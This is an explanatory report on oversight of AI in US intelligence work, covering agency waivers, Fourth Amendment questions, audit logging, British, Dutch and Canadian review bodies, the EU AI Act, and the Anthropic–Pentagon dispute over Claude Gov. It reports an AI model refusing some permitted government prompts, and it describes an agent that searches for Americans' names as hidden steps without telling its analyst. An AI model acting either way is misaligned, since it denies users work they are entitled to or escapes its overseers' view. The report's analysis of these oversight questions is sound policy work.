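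Critics think the new memorandum leaves too little oversight. EPIC, an American privacy group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren had demanded hearings. The administration replies that accountability runs through the chain of command and that earlier rules slowed adoption. It can also point out that the coming policy should match the civilian government's AI rules where possible.

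The critics seem right that a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since it was already illegal. The 2024 list was useful mainly because it ruled out some things that the law might have allowed.

### Waivers

ICD 505's minimum practices for managing AI risk do little to constrain an agency, because the agency may waive them. It must tell the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer within three days, and he passes the waiver to ODNI's civil liberties officer. The directive doesn't give her the power to cancel the waiver. She reports on AI oversight to the director of national intelligence once a year, so she too is part of the chain of command.

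The Department of Homeland Security goes further in a policy that took effect in September 2026. The policy bars improper large-scale monitoring of individuals with AI, but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including that one. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress and no expiry date. That same month, the department's immigration enforcement agency awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. A spokesperson said the agency would check any AI in those services against the policy.

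Agencies need some way to make exceptions. If Varenia's navy started laying mines, an agency would not want to wait three months for a test of a new translation model. An exception that expired after 30 days, and that the agency had to report immediately to an inspector general, would let it respond to the emergency without letting it ignore the rule for years.

### The argument over NSA secrecy

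The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the NSA in April 2024 to obtain internal studies and plans on its use of AI. The civil-liberties case starts with software's ability to transcribe and summarise nearly all the calls the NSA collects. The agency once had to choose which calls its linguists would listen to, and their limited time protected many people whose calls it happened to collect. Without public information, outsiders can't tell how often the software confuses one person with another, whether Americans' messages help to train it, or whether a rule has lapsed.

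The agencies usually answer that disclosing details would help their targets. If Varenia's officers learned that the NSA's software handles a certain dialect poorly, they would use that dialect. Officials add that Congress, inspectors and judges can see what the public can't. Officials can also cite Kosiba's promise that people will carry out repeated legal checks.

That answer is good for some facts and weak for others. A target could exploit a list of the languages on which a model fails, but it is hard to see how he could use the number of waivers an agency granted last year or the number of Americans whom software flagged by mistake. ODNI already publishes yearly statistics on surveillance, including estimates of how many targets some programmes have, and could add these figures. The agencies' case for relying on secret oversight would also be stronger if the privacy board had kept its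 members.

### Does it count as a search if only software reads the message?

In the earlier triage example, the looser filter scanned a million messages and passed 10,094 to a person, of which 9,999 were irrelevant. Suppose Paul Orlo's calls to Varenian ports were among the million. If only human attention counts as an intrusion, the government intruded only on people whose messages were among the 10,094, who may not include Orlo. If the scan itself counts, the government intruded on everyone whose messages were scanned, including him.

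The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether a program's reading of a message is a search. For those who think it isn't, the best comparison may be a police dog. The Court has held that a dog's sniff for drugs is not a search, because it reveals only whether drugs are present. That reasoning fits a program that looks only for copies of one known file. A language model is very different, because it can summarise a man's call to his sister, guess that he is short of money, and answer new questions about him a year later.

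Lower courts have disagreed even about the simpler programs. Google's software matches files in users' accounts with known images of child abuse. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court allowed investigators to open files without a warrant when only the software had examined them. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant. Both cases concerned what a person could do after the software found a match, so neither settles whether the matching was itself a search by the government.

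The Pentagon has broadened its definition of "collected" information. Its 1982 rules treated electronic data as collected only once someone had processed it into intelligible form. The 2016 rules generally treat information as collected when an agency receives it, whether or not the agency keeps it. The older definition would cause great difficulty now, because software makes almost everything intelligible as it arrives.

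A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019) that searching a database of lawfully intercepted messages for information about an American could need its own justification. An analyst who types Paul Orlo's name has clearly run such a search, but an AI agent that she asks about port traffic may search for his name as one of several steps without telling her. If each search needs a reason, the software has to pause until the analyst gives one, or at least block agents from searching for Americans' names by default.

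In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights treated bulk interception as a process that interferes more with privacy at each stage, from the first capture of messages, through automatic selection, to an analyst's reading, and it required safeguards at every stage. This seems the better approach for AI. A machine that discards a call does less harm than an officer who listens to it, but the machine also selects which calls the officer hears and may write the summary she relies on.

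Supporters of machine reading can fairly reply that software may protect privacy. If a filter lets an analyst open 1,000 messages instead of 10,000, the analyst never reads the other 9,000. A judge could take this into account, but only if the agency deletes the messages the filter rejects, because a better model can later reread any that it keeps.

### Reconstructing a judgement

An inspector who wants to know how a Baltimore clerk became part of a naval plot can start with what a colleague would need to retrace the work: the question, the searches, the passages they returned, the model's version and the output. A useful log would also hold:

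- who asked the question, and the legal authority for collecting the material;
- the filter's threshold;
- the model's settings and standing instructions;
- each change a person made to the output;
- who approved the result, and which sources that person had opened.

Even this might not find the mistake, because the software may have merged the two Orlos weeks earlier, when it extracted names from the reports. The assistant would then have retrieved a false record and quoted it accurately. So the log also has to cover the earlier processing, including the software's confidence score for matching the two men. Under ICD 505, agencies should keep data traceable "to the maximum extent practicable". That wording could cover this step, but it could also give a busy agency a reason to omit it.

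Analysts also need to include some of the information in their citations. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* describes a standard for open-source material that ODNI announced in December 2024. According to Federal News Network, the standard covers how officers should cite AI-generated reporting, generative AI and models that classify material. With such a citation, a reader who finds a claim about Paul Orlo could see that it came from software.

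Inspectors will need software too, because random checks are poor at finding rare misuse. If 5,000 officers each make 40 requests a day and one request in 10,000 is improper, an inspector who reads 200 random requests a day will find an improper one about every 50 days. She would find many more if a program picked out requests that name Americans or come from officers outside the relevant office. She would also have to test that program, because an agency could hide a problem by supplying a poor filter.

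### Who answers for the error?

Under ICD 505, intelligence personnel remain responsible for the analysis and decisions they derive from AI. Each agency must also have a process for identifying who is accountable when a system gives an unexpected or wrong answer. In Paul Orlo's case, that could include the engineer who chose how similar two names had to be to count as a match, the manager who approved the tool, the analyst who copied the claim and the investigator who acted on it.

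Blaming only the analyst would be unfair if the system showed her a single record and no sign of a merger, but holding her responsible would be reasonable if the record carried a warning that she ignored. The investigator is also responsible for checking the date of birth before he requests the clerk's phone records, which would probably have ended the matter in five minutes.

None of this gives Paul Orlo much of a remedy. NSPM-11 contains a standard clause that bars anyone from enforcing the memorandum against the government in court. He could complain to an inspector general, who might recommend that the agency correct its files and discipline someone. ICD 505 also requires agencies to have procedures for reporting misuse, anonymously where appropriate, but officers are much more likely than the clerk to know about any misuse.

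### Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

Britain requires its agencies to get independent approval for the most intrusive surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office sends inspectors into the agencies afterwards, and a panel of technical experts advises it on how changing technology affects privacy. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner reports each year to the prime minister, who publishes the report but can leave out sensitive parts.

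Approval in advance doesn't guarantee that the commissioner knows how a system behaves. In 2019 the commissioner learned that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had been holding intercepted data in computer systems without proper control over copying and deletion. People inside MI5 had known of serious problems for years, while commissioners approved warrants on the understanding that it handled the data properly. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully. An agency that deployed a faulty AI assistant could mislead commissioners in the same way, perhaps without realising it.

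In the Netherlands, the TIB reviews permission for the most intrusive powers before the services use them, and the CTIVD investigates what the services did. In a 2022 report on automated searches of open sources, the CTIVD found that Dutch services used commercial tools that could reach billions of pieces of personal data, some of it from leaks. It concluded that the law did not provide a clear enough basis or enough safeguards for such tools. The report is relevant to AI assistants because an officer can learn a great deal about a person's private life by combining items that may each be publicly available.

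Dutch law also forbids the services from acting against a person based solely on automated data analysis. This would help someone in Paul Orlo's position in the Netherlands if an officer did more than approve the machine's result. The CTIVD can issue binding orders in some cases. In 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered the services to destroy five large datasets.

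In Canada, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can see nearly everything the country's agencies hold, except cabinet secrets, but its recommendations are not binding. A separate Intelligence Commissioner has to approve certain ministerial authorisations before they take effect.

| | Approval in advance | Review afterwards | Can the reviewer compel a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | surveillance court, for some collection | inspectors general, committees | inspectors recommend; Congress can legislate or cut funds |
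| Britain | judicial commissioners | the same office | mainly by refusing warrants |
| Netherlands | TIB | CTIVD | in some cases, including complaints |
| Canada | Intelligence Commissioner, for some activities | review agency | no |

All four systems began with controls on collecting information, so they are less suited to overseeing an AI assistant that an agency uses on material it already has. The agency may have a valid warrant for every message in its files and still produce a false picture of someone by combining those messages.

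### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems that an organisation uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Suppose a Dutch intelligence service uses software to rank officials who might be spying for Varenia. The service must obey the Dutch intelligence law, but the AI Act does not apply. If the Dutch police use the same software to assess the reliability of evidence against one of those officials in a criminal case, the Act applies and classifies the software as high-risk.

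The police then have to assign trained people to oversee the software, keep its logs for at least six months and, in many cases, assess its effect on people's rights before using it. The designers have to make human oversight possible. The Act explicitly requires the overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which is more specific than anything in the American directive.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system. Some bans have applied since February 2025, including one on using only a profile or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. Police also face strict limits on live facial recognition in public places.

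The national security exemption is defensible because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. But it gives governments an odd incentive to assign sensitive tasks to their intelligence services instead of their police, since they can avoid the duties that way. If an intelligence service then passes its ranking to the police, they need to know that software produced it. Otherwise, they may treat an automated guess as secret evidence from a reliable source.

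### Anthropic's two limits

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. In 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, began to use a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

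That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

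On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it didn't, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do business with the company. Formal notices under two laws followed in early March, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

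Anthropic won in California. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, and that there was no good evidence Anthropic would sabotage its model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The government had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger, and was discussing the use of a newer model, Mythos. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier.

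The appeals court in Washington, which had refused in April to suspend the other designation, upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks it was supposed to perform. The judges wrote that the question under this law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions, because this law did not require a bad motive.

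Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as the quotation in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* shows. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she held the opposite view, apparently by mistake.

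As a result, the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. This directly affects intelligence work, because the NSA, the NGA and the Defense Intelligence Agency are part of the department, but the CIA is not.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, was that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C.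 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted the full court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision.

### Is a supplier's contract a legitimate check?

The case against letting suppliers rule out lawful uses is partly about democracy. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces and intelligence agencies may do, but nobody elected Anthropic. If one supplier can rule out a lawful use, another can rule out a different one, perhaps for worse reasons, and an officer in a crisis has to remember which model will do what. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (2026), argues that Lin gave too little weight to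 the uncertainty this creates when a military mission depends on the supplier.

The White House took the same view in NSPM-11. Agencies must make sure no company can disable or weaken an AI system they rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the new policy, unless the agency head grants a waiver of up to a year.

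Anthropic's supporters can answer that a company is free to decide what it sells and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The supplier may also know better than the buyer where its model fails. An engineer can warn the Air Force that an engine will break above a certain speed without claiming the right to command the aircraft. The argument about expertise applies well to autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's objection was largely about reliability, but less well to surveillance, where a more capable model would increase Anthropic's concern.

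The phrase "all lawful uses" also leaves a gap. Agencies can buy information about Americans' movements and habits from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. An AI assistant could combine that information into detailed profiles of millions of people, and much of this work might be legal because Congress never considered it. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026).

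In practice, though, the contract was a weak check. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude, and it could not enforce the contract's terms by technical means. If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to profile every American who had phoned Varenia, the company would not have known. The system recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. An inspector general might have been able to get them.

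A model can refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, even when the contract allows the request. The dispute tended to blur the contract's terms with the model's training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that it refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The department's fear of unexpected refusals therefore had some basis. It could have addressed much of that fear by testing each new version before using it, without labeling the company a security risk.

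A supplier's refusal to sell is legitimate, and in this case it made officials argue in public about surveillance that they would normally discuss in secret. But Anthropic's terms protected Americans only while the company held to them and the department kept buying Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Congress could write the limit on mass surveillance into law so that it applied to every model, and could give inspectors access to the logs.
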